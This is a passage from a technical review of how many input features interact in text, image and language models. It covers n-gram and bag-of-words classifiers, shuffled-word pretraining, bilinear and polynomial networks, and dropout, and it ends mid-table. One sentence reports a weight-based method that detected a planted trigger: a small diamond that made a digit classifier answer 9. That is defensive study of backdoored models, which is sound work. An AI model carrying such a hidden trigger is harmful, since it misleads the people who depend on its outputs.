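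The useful distance also depends on the task and the image resolution. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) reports that a network identified the tree species from a single patch of bark 75.2% of the time when patches were 160 pixels wide, and 89.3% when they were 512 pixels wide. A larger patch also contains more separate pieces of evidence, so this rise doesn't prove that distant pixels interact. Whole-image accuracy, which combines many patches, also rose with patch size and levelled off near 512 pixels.

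Brendel and Bethge propose using BagNets to put a lower bound on the accuracy achievable on a task when features interact only within a given distance. A better patch model could raise this bound, so the gap of about five points between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 probably overestimates what ResNet-50 gains from interactions beyond 33 pixels. Ordinary networks have become considerably more accurate on ImageNet since 2019, so a current estimate would need a patch model trained with the same newer methods.

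## Text: models that add up words and short phrases

The oldest text classifiers add up evidence from words, much as a BagNet adds up evidence from image patches. A bag-of-words model gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and compares the total with a threshold. If each feature is the word at one position, so that feature 3 is the third word, this model has order 1 and the same shape function at every position. A model that adds up weights for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, caps the interaction order at n and allows interactions only between words in the same run.

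Interaction order differs from context length, the number of words a model uses. A bag-of-words model uses every word of a 1,000-word review but has order 1. A trigram table, which predicts the next word from the two before it, uses only two words but allows any interaction between them. The order can't exceed the context length, but it can be much lower.

Interaction order is also independent of word order. A network that ignores word positions can model interactions among any number of words, but it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". An additive model with a separate weight for each word at each position can distinguish them.

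### A negated sentence

In the sentence "It is not a very good film", a bag-of-words model might give "good" a weight of +2, "not" a weight of −1 and the other words 0. The total is +1, so the model classifies the sentence as praise. A weight of −3 for "not" would correct this error, but "not a bad film" would then score even lower than "a bad film".

Adding two-word phrases doesn't help, because the relevant ones are "not a", "a very" and "very good", and the last is usually praise. The four-word phrase "not a very good" would correct the score if it occurred often enough in the training data. But the effect involves only two of the four words. A term for "not" followed by "good" a few words later, with a weight of −4, brings the total to −3. This interaction has order 2 but a context length of 4, so an n-gram model needs phrases of up to four words to express it.

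*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to write the weights of small transformers without training them. Its best sentiment classifier adds up evidence from 1,515 hand-written word patterns. Before the sum, an attention layer detects an earlier negating word and flips any positive evidence that follows it. This is roughly the pairwise term above, applied to all positive patterns at once.

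An additive model loses little accuracy to negation if negation is rare. Suppose each sentence contains one adjective, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and one sentence in ten negates the adjective, reversing the verdict. The adjective alone gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and a model of order 1 explains 64% of the variance. If half the sentences contained a negation, the model would explain none of the variance.

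### Adding up embedded phrases

An n-gram model needs a weight for every phrase, and most phrases are rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² trigrams. In the Financial Phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news, 91% of the trigrams in the training data occur only once, according to Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. Their model, Aug-GAM, gets around this with BERT, a transformer from 2018 that they first fine-tuned on each dataset:

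1. Split the text into n-grams, with n chosen by cross-validation.
2. Run each n-gram through BERT on its own, which turns it into a vector.
3. Add up the vectors and fit a linear model to the sum.

Because the last step is linear, each phrase contributes a single number, the dot product of its vector with the learned weights. These numbers are stored in a lookup table, so predictions no longer require BERT. BERT can combine the words within a phrase in any way, but the model only adds across phrases, so the interaction order is capped at n. Training fits one weight vector whose length doesn't depend on the number of phrases, and similar phrases get similar contributions. Phrases that never occurred in training also get contributions, much as a factorization machine gives a weight to a feature cross that was absent from its training data.

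| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of n-grams | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| BERT vectors of single words, added up | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Aug-GAM | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The second and third rows come from nearly the same procedure but differ in phrase length, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of raising the cap. Allowing neighbouring words to interact adds between 2.3 and 6.4 points. These interactions are useful even though the accuracy of ordinary n-gram models levelled off or fell as n grew. Those models use a separate weight for each phrase, which is too hard to estimate.

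BERT is still 4 to 6 points ahead of Aug-GAM. Some of the lead must come from interactions between words that no short phrase contains, like "not" and "good" above when they are further apart. Some probably comes from how Aug-GAM is fitted, because BERT learned from running text and may handle isolated fragments less well. Singh and colleagues think Aug-GAM gains little on the tweets because tweets require fewer high-order interactions, but BERT's lead there (4.1 points) is only slightly smaller than on the other datasets.

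Phrases seem to be enough for most texts. When Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest, accuracy fell by only about half a point on average.

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) tests a rule learner called CLIPPER on raw text and on only the set of words in each text. With 750 training examples, its error was 6.9% on the raw text and 9.0% on the set of words. Boosted one-split trees, which have order 1, had an error of 11.3%.

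### Topic and inference

Topic classification is the easiest task for an additive model, because a post about hockey usually contains many hockey words and no single word decides the topic. Dubey and colleagues' pairwise polynomial nearly matched a neural network on newsgroup posts. Mehta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write a list of keyword rules for sorting questions into six types by the kind of answer expected, and the rules classified 87.3% of test questions correctly.

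Inference tasks give the model a premise and a hypothesis and ask whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. An additive model cannot do this properly. Changing the premise from "The man is asleep" to "The man is awake" should reverse the answers for the hypotheses "He is asleep" and "He is awake", but in an additive model it moves the scores of both hypotheses by the same amount. The task needs interactions of at least order 2, between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis. Paraphrase detection has the same structure, and it was the only one of four language tasks on which the hand-written transformers did no better than always giving the most common answer.

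Benchmarks can hide this need. Some inference datasets contain accidental cues, such as wording typical of one class's hypotheses, that an additive model can use without comparing the two texts. Another known shortcut, counting the words the texts share, needs only pairwise terms.

### Shuffled words

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles with the words of each sentence shuffled. After fine-tuning on ordinary text for each task, it scored on average only 3.3 points below the same network pretrained on normal sentences. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tested the same models on harder tasks. The table combines both sets of results and includes a network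 that received no information about word positions during or after pretraining.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 72.8% | 60.4% | 23.5% |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% |

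Shuffling changes only the order of the words, so a shuffled model can still learn which words tend to occur together, in groups of any size. High scores after shuffling are therefore weak evidence about interaction order. The last column doesn't measure additive models either, because the network without positions can combine words freely. That network was also badly trained, scoring 63.4% on MNLI, below the 65.7% reached by a network with no pretraining.

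The shuffled network could also learn word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning texts as well, accuracy barely fell on two tasks that compare or match questions and sentences. It stayed above 80% on sentiment, MNLI and one paraphrase task. It fell most on PAWS, on RTE (a small inference dataset) and on judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Ravishankar and colleagues dispute that the pretraining removed word order. The software shuffled whole words before splitting them into smaller pieces, so each word's pieces stayed together in the right order. Words in short sentences also often kept some of their original neighbours. A linear classifier correctly identified which of two words came first 65% to 72% of the time using the shuffled network's internal vectors, about 81% using the normal network's, and 50% to 53% using those of the network without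 positions.

Their other objection is that shuffling will not hurt a model on tasks it can solve from word content and accidental cues. On six tasks that depend more on context, shuffled pretraining lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. Researchers had filtered out examples with easy cues from two of the six, WinoGrande and ReCoRD, and the losses on those two are large. Guessing gets half the WinoGrande questions right, so shuffling removed more than half of the normal network's gain over guessing. In a typical question, Sid explains his theory to Mark but "he couldn't convince him", and the model has to work out who "he" is. Swapping the two names changes the answer but not the set of words.

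Many ordinary sentences can be understood from their words alone, without word order. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports that people and a language model could infer who did what to whom without word order in about 85% to 90% of sampled sentences. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) found that scrambling the words almost never changed models' predictions on SST-2. On RTE, when word order carried information that the words did not, predictions before and after scrambling agreed little more often than chance.

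Scrambling word order hurts accuracy more when models fill in missing words than when they classify text. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), two multilingual models chose the right word 44% and 33% of the time in normal sentences, but almost never in fully scrambled sentences in any language tested. Part of this drop may occur because scrambled sentences are unlike the models' training data.

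### Predicting the next word

An n-gram language model counts which words followed each run of n − 1 words in its training text. If "the tired dog" occurs twice, once before "slept" and once before "barked", the raw counts give those two words a probability of 50% each and every other word zero. If any other word follows the phrase in a test text, the average loss is infinite. Smoothing avoids this by mixing in the counts for shorter runs, such as "tired dog" and "dog", which are less specific but far more common.

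Even so, data quickly become sparse as n-grams get longer. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 480 million tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 22,800 are distinct. That vocabulary allows 520 million pairs and 12 trillion triples. The loss of an n-gram table therefore reflects both its short context and the error from estimating each entry separately, and the gap between its loss and a neural network's overstates how much high-order interaction the text contains.

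Nguyen compared transformers with rules that predict the next token from n-gram counts in the transformers' training data. On TinyStories, his main transformer had a loss of 1.11, equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Each rule takes the last few tokens and keeps, drops or replaces each one with a wildcard. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, and another counts what followed "the", any token, then "dog". For each prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. He also tested a fixed rule, backoff, which uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data. The table shows how often the rule's most likely token matched the transformer's.

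| Tokens of context | TinyStories, best rule | TinyStories, backoff | Wikipedia, best rule | Wikipedia, backoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 52.7% | 54.4% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 43.7% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 43.9% |

A slightly different measure of closeness gives the paper's headline figures of 79% for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia.

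On Wikipedia, backoff gains nothing from more than four tokens, even with 4.4 billion tokens of training text. By that second measure, its probabilities are closest to the transformer's with three tokens of context and get further away as the limit rises to seven. Long matches are probably too rare to give good estimates, but backoff uses them anyway. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes how a transformer can avoid this. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that finds earlier places in the text resembling the current one and copies what came next. The paper proves that an induction head can also use partial matches, giving more weight to closer ones, which works like smoothing.

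The best-rule columns are weaker evidence for low order than the seven-token limit on each rule suggests, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. There are 378 rules to choose from at seven tokens, so the choice alone can carry up to 8.6 bits of information per token, and it may depend on the whole preceding text. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them. Backoff makes no such choice, so it is the fairer comparison for a model whose order is actually capped, although better smoothing would improve it.

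As transformers grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their loss on Wikipedia fell from 2.63 to 2.26, but the best rule still matched 64% to 65% of their predictions. The larger model may mostly have become better at selecting which short-context statistics to use. Early in training, transformers' predictions also temporarily resemble the simplest n-gram statistics.

Comparing a count table with a transformer doesn't separate the effect of interaction order from that of context length. A cleaner test would train neural networks on a fixed number of recent words, or build them from bilinear layers, whose polynomial degree is known. In an experiment by Joe O'Connor and Jacob Andreas, cited by Ravishankar and colleagues, shuffling words within the sentences of the middle and far context had only a modest effect on GPT-2's ability to predict the next word. Distant text may therefore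 work largely as a bag of words that indicates the topic, which requires a long context but perhaps only low-order interactions.

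## Networks built from products instead of elementwise nonlinearities

An ordinary network layer applies a fixed curve, such as a ReLU, to each weighted sum of its inputs. The curve is not a polynomial, so even one layer can create interactions among any number of its inputs. A bilinear layer uses a multiplication instead:

g(x) = (W₁x) * (W₂x)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A third matrix usually mixes the entries of g(x) to produce the layer's output. Cross networks in recommender systems multiply by the original input at every layer, whereas a bilinear layer multiplies two maps of its own input.

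Each entry of g(x) is a product of two weighted sums. If the first has weights w and the second has weights v, multiplying them out gives a term wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of inputs. Every output of the layer is therefore a quadratic form, xᵀQx, where the matrix Q holds a weight for each pair. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of the two corresponding entries of Q matters, so we can always choose a symmetric Q.

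### A layer with two inputs

Consider a layer with two hidden units:

- g₁ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂) = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂²
- g₂ = x₁ · x₁ = x₁²

If the output is y = g₁ − g₂, the x₁² terms cancel and y = 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂². The symmetric matrix Q has 0 and 3 on its diagonal and 2 in both other entries. Its eigenvalues are 4 and −1, with eigenvectors along (1, 2) and (2, −1), so

y = 4(x₁ + 2x₂)²/5 − (2x₁ − x₂)²/5

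At x = (1, 1), both formulas give 7. The output has order 2 in x₁ and x₂ but order 1 along the eigenvectors.

This layer gives the same output for x and −x because it has no linear terms. Adding constants to the two factors introduces them, as in (x₁ + 1)x₁ = x₁² + x₁. Pearce and colleagues trained most of their models without such constants and saw no loss of accuracy. The exception was a task that required comparing a similarity score with a threshold.

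### Degree doubles with every layer

A stack of L bilinear layers can reach degree 2ᴸ, so a network with low-degree layers can still model high-order interactions among its original inputs. Ten layers are enough for an interaction among all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 greyscale image.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained χ-nets, which are stacks of bilinear layers, on greyscale images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. After training, a χ-net is a polynomial in the pixels up to the final softmax, which turns its scores into class probabilities. The table compares χ-nets with ReLU networks of the same depth.

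| Layers | Highest possible degree | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

A linear model reached only 23%, so products of two pixels supply most of the accuracy. One likely reason is that house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light. A single pixel's brightness is therefore a poor guide to the digit, but the product of two pixels' differences from the average brightness stays the same when the contrast flips. Raising the possible degree from 2 to 16 adds 2.7 points, but the ReLU network gains 2.3 points from the same extra layers, so some of the improvement may come from the network being larger.

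The three-layer χ-net also used much less than its permitted degree. About 90% of the weight norm in its first two layers was in interactions with a constant input, which makes those layers close to linear. Most of the multiplication happened in the last layer. Weight norm does not measure explained variance, so a small high-degree part could still matter for some images. All of these networks also perform poorly on this dataset, where convolutional networks classify more than 95% of digits correctly.

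### Bilinear layers in language models

Between its attention layers, a transformer has small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several replacements for them, each of which multiplies two linear projections of the input elementwise. The gated linear unit (GLU) applies a sigmoid to one projection before the multiplication, SwiGLU applies x · sigmoid(x) instead, and the bilinear version applies no nonlinearity to either projection.

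Shazeer trained a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers to fill in missing stretches of web text. The gated and bilinear layers have three matrices instead of two, so he made them a third narrower to keep the number of parameters the same. The table shows the loss on held-out text, where lower is better, and the scores after fine-tuning on three sets of language tasks.

| Layer | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (F1) |
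|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 90.87 |
| GELU (a smoothed ReLU) | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 | 90.79 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 90.69 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 91.06 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 91.03 |

The bilinear layer has a lower loss than ReLU, GELU and the original GLU, and it achieves about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Shazeer trained each model once for the full length, but in shorter runs repeated four times, the differences between the bilinear, ReLU and SwiGLU layers were all larger than the spread between repeats. The fine-tuning scores are noisier, and earlier runs of the same kind of model varied by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the bilinear layer's lower GLUE score than SwiGLU's is at most weak evidence of a real difference.

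Capping the degree of these layers at 2 thus made them more accurate than ReLU layers and slightly less accurate than SwiGLU layers. The advantage over ReLU can't come from expressing interactions better, since a wide enough ReLU layer can approximate any product. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theory as still poorly understood and looks for an explanation in how gating affects optimization.

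In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, using models with six layers and about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers, 1.332 for gated layers with a ReLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU matched the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes. Bilinear layers are faster to compute, and after equal training time the losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336, in the same order. The disadvantage of bilinear layers would therefore matter mainly when data are scarce.

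Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to bilinear layers. TinyLlama uses SwiGLU, whose activation function can be written as x · sigmoid(βx). At β = 0 this function is linear, which makes the layer bilinear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same further training with its original activation function, and the gap was still shrinking. The 400 million tokens are about 0.013% of the 3 trillion in TinyLlama's original training, so a longer conversion would probably leave a smaller gap.

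### Reading the weights of a bilinear layer

Interpretability researchers like bilinear layers because the weights alone determine every interaction inside the layer. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, contrasts this with a ReLU layer, where the active units depend on the input. One has to run a ReLU layer to know how it combines its inputs.

Sharkey expanded a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer into a fixed list of terms. Each factor in the bilinear layer's product receives the word's own vector plus the output of every attention head, so with 12 heads, each factor has 13 sources and there are 169 pairs of sources. The expansion doesn't break down the attention patterns, which come from a softmax.

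Pearce and colleagues work backwards from an output that has a meaning, such as the score for the digit 5. They collect the layer's pairwise weights for that output into one symmetric matrix and compute its eigenvectors, as in the example with two inputs. The output is then

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each v is a direction in the input and each λ is its eigenvalue. SPAM, the polynomial model for tables, has the same form, but it learns the directions during training, whereas here they come from the trained weights.

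On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the directions with large eigenvalues often look like parts of digits. For example, two of the top directions for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke in slightly different places. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping only ten directions per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in a model with 300 dimensions. The layer could weight 45,150 distinct pairs (including squares) for each digit, but it needed very few combinations of them.

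In a language model trained on TinyStories, one bilinear layer contains a version of the negation effect that bag-of-words models miss. Pearce and colleagues found inputs and outputs with recognisable meanings using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns. One output pattern appears after words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words like "good". Its largest interactions are between two input patterns, one for negation and one that predicts negative words, and neither has much effect alone.

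This output has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), as expected for a product of two inputs, because one direction adds the inputs and the other subtracts them. Using only these two directions gave a correlation of 0.66 with the output pattern when it was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across models of up to 335 million parameters, two directions were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most output patterns.

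The correlations depend on how long the autoencoder trains. In one model, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the autoencoder's error. A low correlation may therefore reflect a poor choice of output patterns rather than a complicated layer.

Decomposing several layers at once is harder because each direction in the last layer becomes an output of the layer before it, and each output has its own set of directions. With 300 dimensions, one output leads to 300 directions in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before and 27 million in a third. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg doubt that the full tree of directions would be useful for large models. Dooms and colleagues avoid the tree by finding one set of important directions per layer, based on their effect on the whole network. This let them discard about 70% of the dimensions in their three-layer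 χ-net without losing accuracy.

### Removing softmax from attention

Replacing only the nonlinearities in a transformer's feedforward networks with products does not make the whole model a polynomial. Attention scores each word against the others, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential is not a polynomial of any finite degree, and the division makes each weight depend on every word the layer attends to.

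Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the product of two sets of scores. Each score is a product of two word vectors, so the attention weight has degree 4, and multiplying it by the content of the attended word gives degree 5. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) combines bilinear attention with bilinear layers to build a transformer from polynomial parts. A bilinear layer doubles the degree, so one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer reaches degree 10, and two such blocks reach degree 100.

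One layer of bilinear attention has order 2 when counted in word positions, which is lower than its polynomial degree, because each term involves only the current word and one attended word, however often their vectors appear in the product. The bilinear layer after it multiplies two such sums, so it can combine the current word with two others. The epistatic transformer for proteins uses the same property of attention to strictly cap the interaction order, but in bilinear transformers the order keeps growing.

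Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, combining SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Switching from SwiGLU to bilinear layers made almost no difference, while the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data.

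That figure is uncertain for several reasons. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, and reaching a fixed loss quickly doesn't guarantee a good final loss. In models the size of the smallest GPT-2, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because other people had tuned the training settings for softmax attention at that size. He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax, which seems reasonable given one set of runs.

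*PoM* (2026) replaces attention with a polynomial mixer whose computation grows linearly with text length. A hybrid version scored 29.0% on ARC-easy with degree 2 and 29.5% with degree 3, against 29.4% for ordinary attention. On HellaSwag the scores were 33.8%, 33.4% and 33.3%, in the same order. Both tests mostly offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and models this weak can't show much about the value of a higher degree. The paper attributes the small effect of degree to the short texts in these benchmarks.

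Some researchers want polynomial networks for privacy rather than interpretability. A server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it can't directly apply an exponential or a ReLU. *MOAI* (2026) therefore replaces the nonlinear functions in a trained transformer with polynomial approximations. Its approximation of the tanh inside GELU has degree 23 and is accurate only for inputs between −20 and 10. The degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of that range. Training a network with products from the start avoids these high degrees, because the network adapts to multiplication instead of approximating other functions.

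### Polynomial networks for images

Π-nets, which Grigorios Chrysos and colleagues introduced in 2020, build a polynomial step by step. The first step is a linear map of the input z, and each later step computes

xₙ = (Uₙz) * xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₁

where Uₙ is a learned matrix. The multiplication by z raises the degree by one, and the added term keeps the lower degrees. Feeding the output of one such block into another multiplies their degrees, so two blocks of degree 4 give degree 16.

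Among later designs, the regularized polynomial networks of 2023 use carefully chosen initialization, normalization and regularization. MONet, from 2024, divides the image into patches. Each of its layers multiplies the outputs of two linear maps and adds one of those outputs back, which makes it a bilinear layer with a linear term. The table compares the approximate top-1 ImageNet accuracy of these networks with that of standard networks with a similar number of parameters.

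| Polynomial network | Accuracy | Standard network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-net without activation functions | about 65% | ResNet-18 | about 70% |
| Regularized polynomial network | about 70% | ResNet-18 | about 70% |
| MONet (larger version) | about 81% | Swin-T | about 81% |

The gap of about five points in the first row closed without the polynomial becoming more expressive, so most of it came from how the early networks were trained. Similarly, a better fitting procedure for GA2Ms removed accuracy losses that had seemed to come from leaving out higher-order interactions.

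None of these networks is limited to low-order interactions between pixels. Eighteen layers that each double the degree can reach a degree of 262,144, which is more than the 150,528 colour values in a standard ImageNet input. MONet's accuracy shows that image classifiers can do without elementwise nonlinearities, but the network puts no useful limit on how many pixels can interact.

### Instability and normalization

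Products make training fragile because they amplify changes in scale. In a stack of L bilinear layers without constants or shortcut connections, multiplying the input by c multiplies the output by c raised to the power 2ᴸ. An input 10% larger produces an output about 2.1 times as large after three layers, and about 10⁴² times as large after ten. A ReLU stack without constants would produce an output 10% larger at any depth. Gradients grow and shrink in a similar way, so slightly poor starting weights can stop training.

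Most of these networks therefore normalize the vector before each layer, which can stop them from being polynomials. LayerNorm, the usual choice in transformers, divides each vector by the spread of its entries, so the result is not a polynomial in the input. RMSNorm divides by the root of the average squared entry, r. A bilinear layer after RMSNorm returns (W₁x) * (W₂x)/r². Every output has the same divisor, so the ratios between outputs are still ratios of quadratic forms, which is partly why Riggs treats RMSNorm as compatible with his analysis. But the division removes any strict cap on order, as it did in Bietti's kernels for images. Riggs also normalizes the vectors from which attention computes its scores, and he accepts that this part of his model is not polynomial.

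A network can keep the benefit of rescaling and remain polynomial if the divisor is a constant. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average over batches of training examples, then absorb the final value into a neighbouring weight matrix. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) does much the same in its fully polynomial models, replacing each image's statistics with a running estimate. Its smallest versions also train without two common forms of regularization, and those with attention use a different optimizer from their LayerNorm counterparts. Because training changes along with normalization, a difference in accuracy between the versions can't be attributed to either alone. A constant divisor also gives less protection against unusually large inputs after training, since it doesn't increase with the size of the input.

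### What a small cost would prove

If a fully polynomial transformer matched a standard one at every size, researchers could conclude that pairwise products are enough inside each layer, provided that the network learns what to multiply. This would help interpretability, because a list of pairs describes a layer much more simply than a list of interactions of every order. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues already use pairwise descriptions to compare entire networks from their weights. They trained a digit classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, and their measure detected the change without using any image that contained the diamond.

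However, the match would be weak evidence about the order of interactions the task requires between words or pixels, because a late layer's inputs are features that earlier layers computed, and each may depend on hundreds of words. In the negation circuit, the layer multiplies two inputs, but the pattern that predicts a negative word could depend on most of a story.

A large loss of accuracy would be just as hard to interpret. It could come from exploding values, settings tuned for other types of layers, or too little data, as the history of Π-nets and Riggs's smaller models suggest.

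Networks that are exactly polynomial allow a more direct test. Multiplying the input by c multiplies the degree-k part of the output by cᵏ, so evaluating a three-layer χ-net on the same image at nine different scales is enough to separate its parts of degree 0 to 8. An experimenter could then measure accuracy with the highest-degree parts removed. A part of degree k has interaction order at most k, so good accuracy from the low-degree parts would be evidence that the trained network needs only low-order interactions among pixels. Poor accuracy would be weaker evidence that it needs high-order interactions, because large terms can cancel, as they did in the energies of hydrogen clusters. Retraining a network with the lower degree cap would show whether the task needed the removed terms or whether only that particular solution used them.

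## Networks nudged toward low or high orders during training

A training procedure can make some interaction orders harder to learn without forbidding them. The architecture stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from what the network learns, not what it can express. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, does this as a side effect, and some researchers have designed penalties that target particular orders.

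### Dropout

At every training step, input dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero, and activation dropout does the same to the outputs of hidden units. If input dropout removes each feature with probability p, all k features in a k-way interaction remain with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) compares this probability with the number of possible k-way interactions, which grows with k. The table makes the same comparison for 25 features and p = 0.5.

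| Features in the interaction | Chance that all survive | Possible interactions | Chance times number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 300 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2,300 | 288 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 12,650 | 791 |

At this dropout rate, the two trends don't quite cancel, although Lengerich and colleagues say they effectively do. The last column rises until k = 8, where it reaches about 4,200. But its sum over all orders is only about 25,000, compared with 33.6 million possible interactions.

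Dropout also shrinks the interactions that a model learns. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃, each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model has a single weight for this product. At p = 0.5, standard software doubles the inputs that aren't dropped to keep their average size the same. The product is then eight times its normal size with probability 1/8 and zero otherwise, so the weight that minimizes squared error is 1/8. With dropout switched off for testing, the model predicts an eighth of the true interaction. The same calculation for a single feature gives half of its true effect.

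Lengerich and colleagues prove that, averaged over the random zeros, a product of k features shrinks by the factor (1 − p)ᵏ, and the parts of the gradient that depend on k features shrink in the same way. In the earlier function 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂x₃, this shrinkage raises the single features' share of the variance from 80% to 95%. They add that more data can't remove the bias. That holds for the one-weight model, but a flexible network could in principle avoid part of it by learning to respond differently when inputs are missing.

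One experiment used networks trained on pure noise, with 1,500 rows, 25 features and a target unrelated to any of them, so every learned interaction was spurious. The orders of the interactions were measured by fitting boosted trees of depth 1 to a network's output, then trees of depth 2 to what remained, and so on. In networks with 32 units per layer, both input dropout and activation dropout weakened the spurious effects, especially those of high order. With 128 units per layer, input dropout worked just as well, but activation dropout had little effect. Activation dropout discourages combinations of hidden units, but a single hidden unit can already combine many features.

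Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was a poor substitute. It suppressed high-order interactions only when strong enough to make training unstable, and at higher strengths the networks learned constant functions.

On tasks with real interactions, dropout should reduce accuracy. Predicting bicycle rentals in New York involves interactions of orders 2 and 3, and the best dropout rate for that task was zero. Lengerich and colleagues also added k columns of random numbers to a set of newsgroup posts and moved a post to a new class whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3. But for k = 2 and k = 3, accuracy stayed between 38% and 41% at every rate from 0 to 0.5, with standard deviations of one to three points, so the experiment gives little evidence about which rate is best. The best rate is also a poor measure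 of a task's interaction order because it tends to fall as the training set grows.

### Order as the amount of context

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, use the word "order" for something else: the number of other variables present when they measure the interaction between two variables. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose two variables, such as two patches of an image, and m others as context.
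2. Replace everything else with average values.
3. Combine four outputs of the network as Archipelago does for SIANs (both variables present, minus each one alone, plus neither), keeping the context in place each time.
4. Average the result over many contexts of size m.

An example with 12 features, the number in one of their tables, shows how this differs from interaction order. Each feature equals 1 when present and 0 when missing. The last three columns show the measured interaction between features 1 and 2.

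| Function | Interaction order | No context | 5 other features | All 10 other features |
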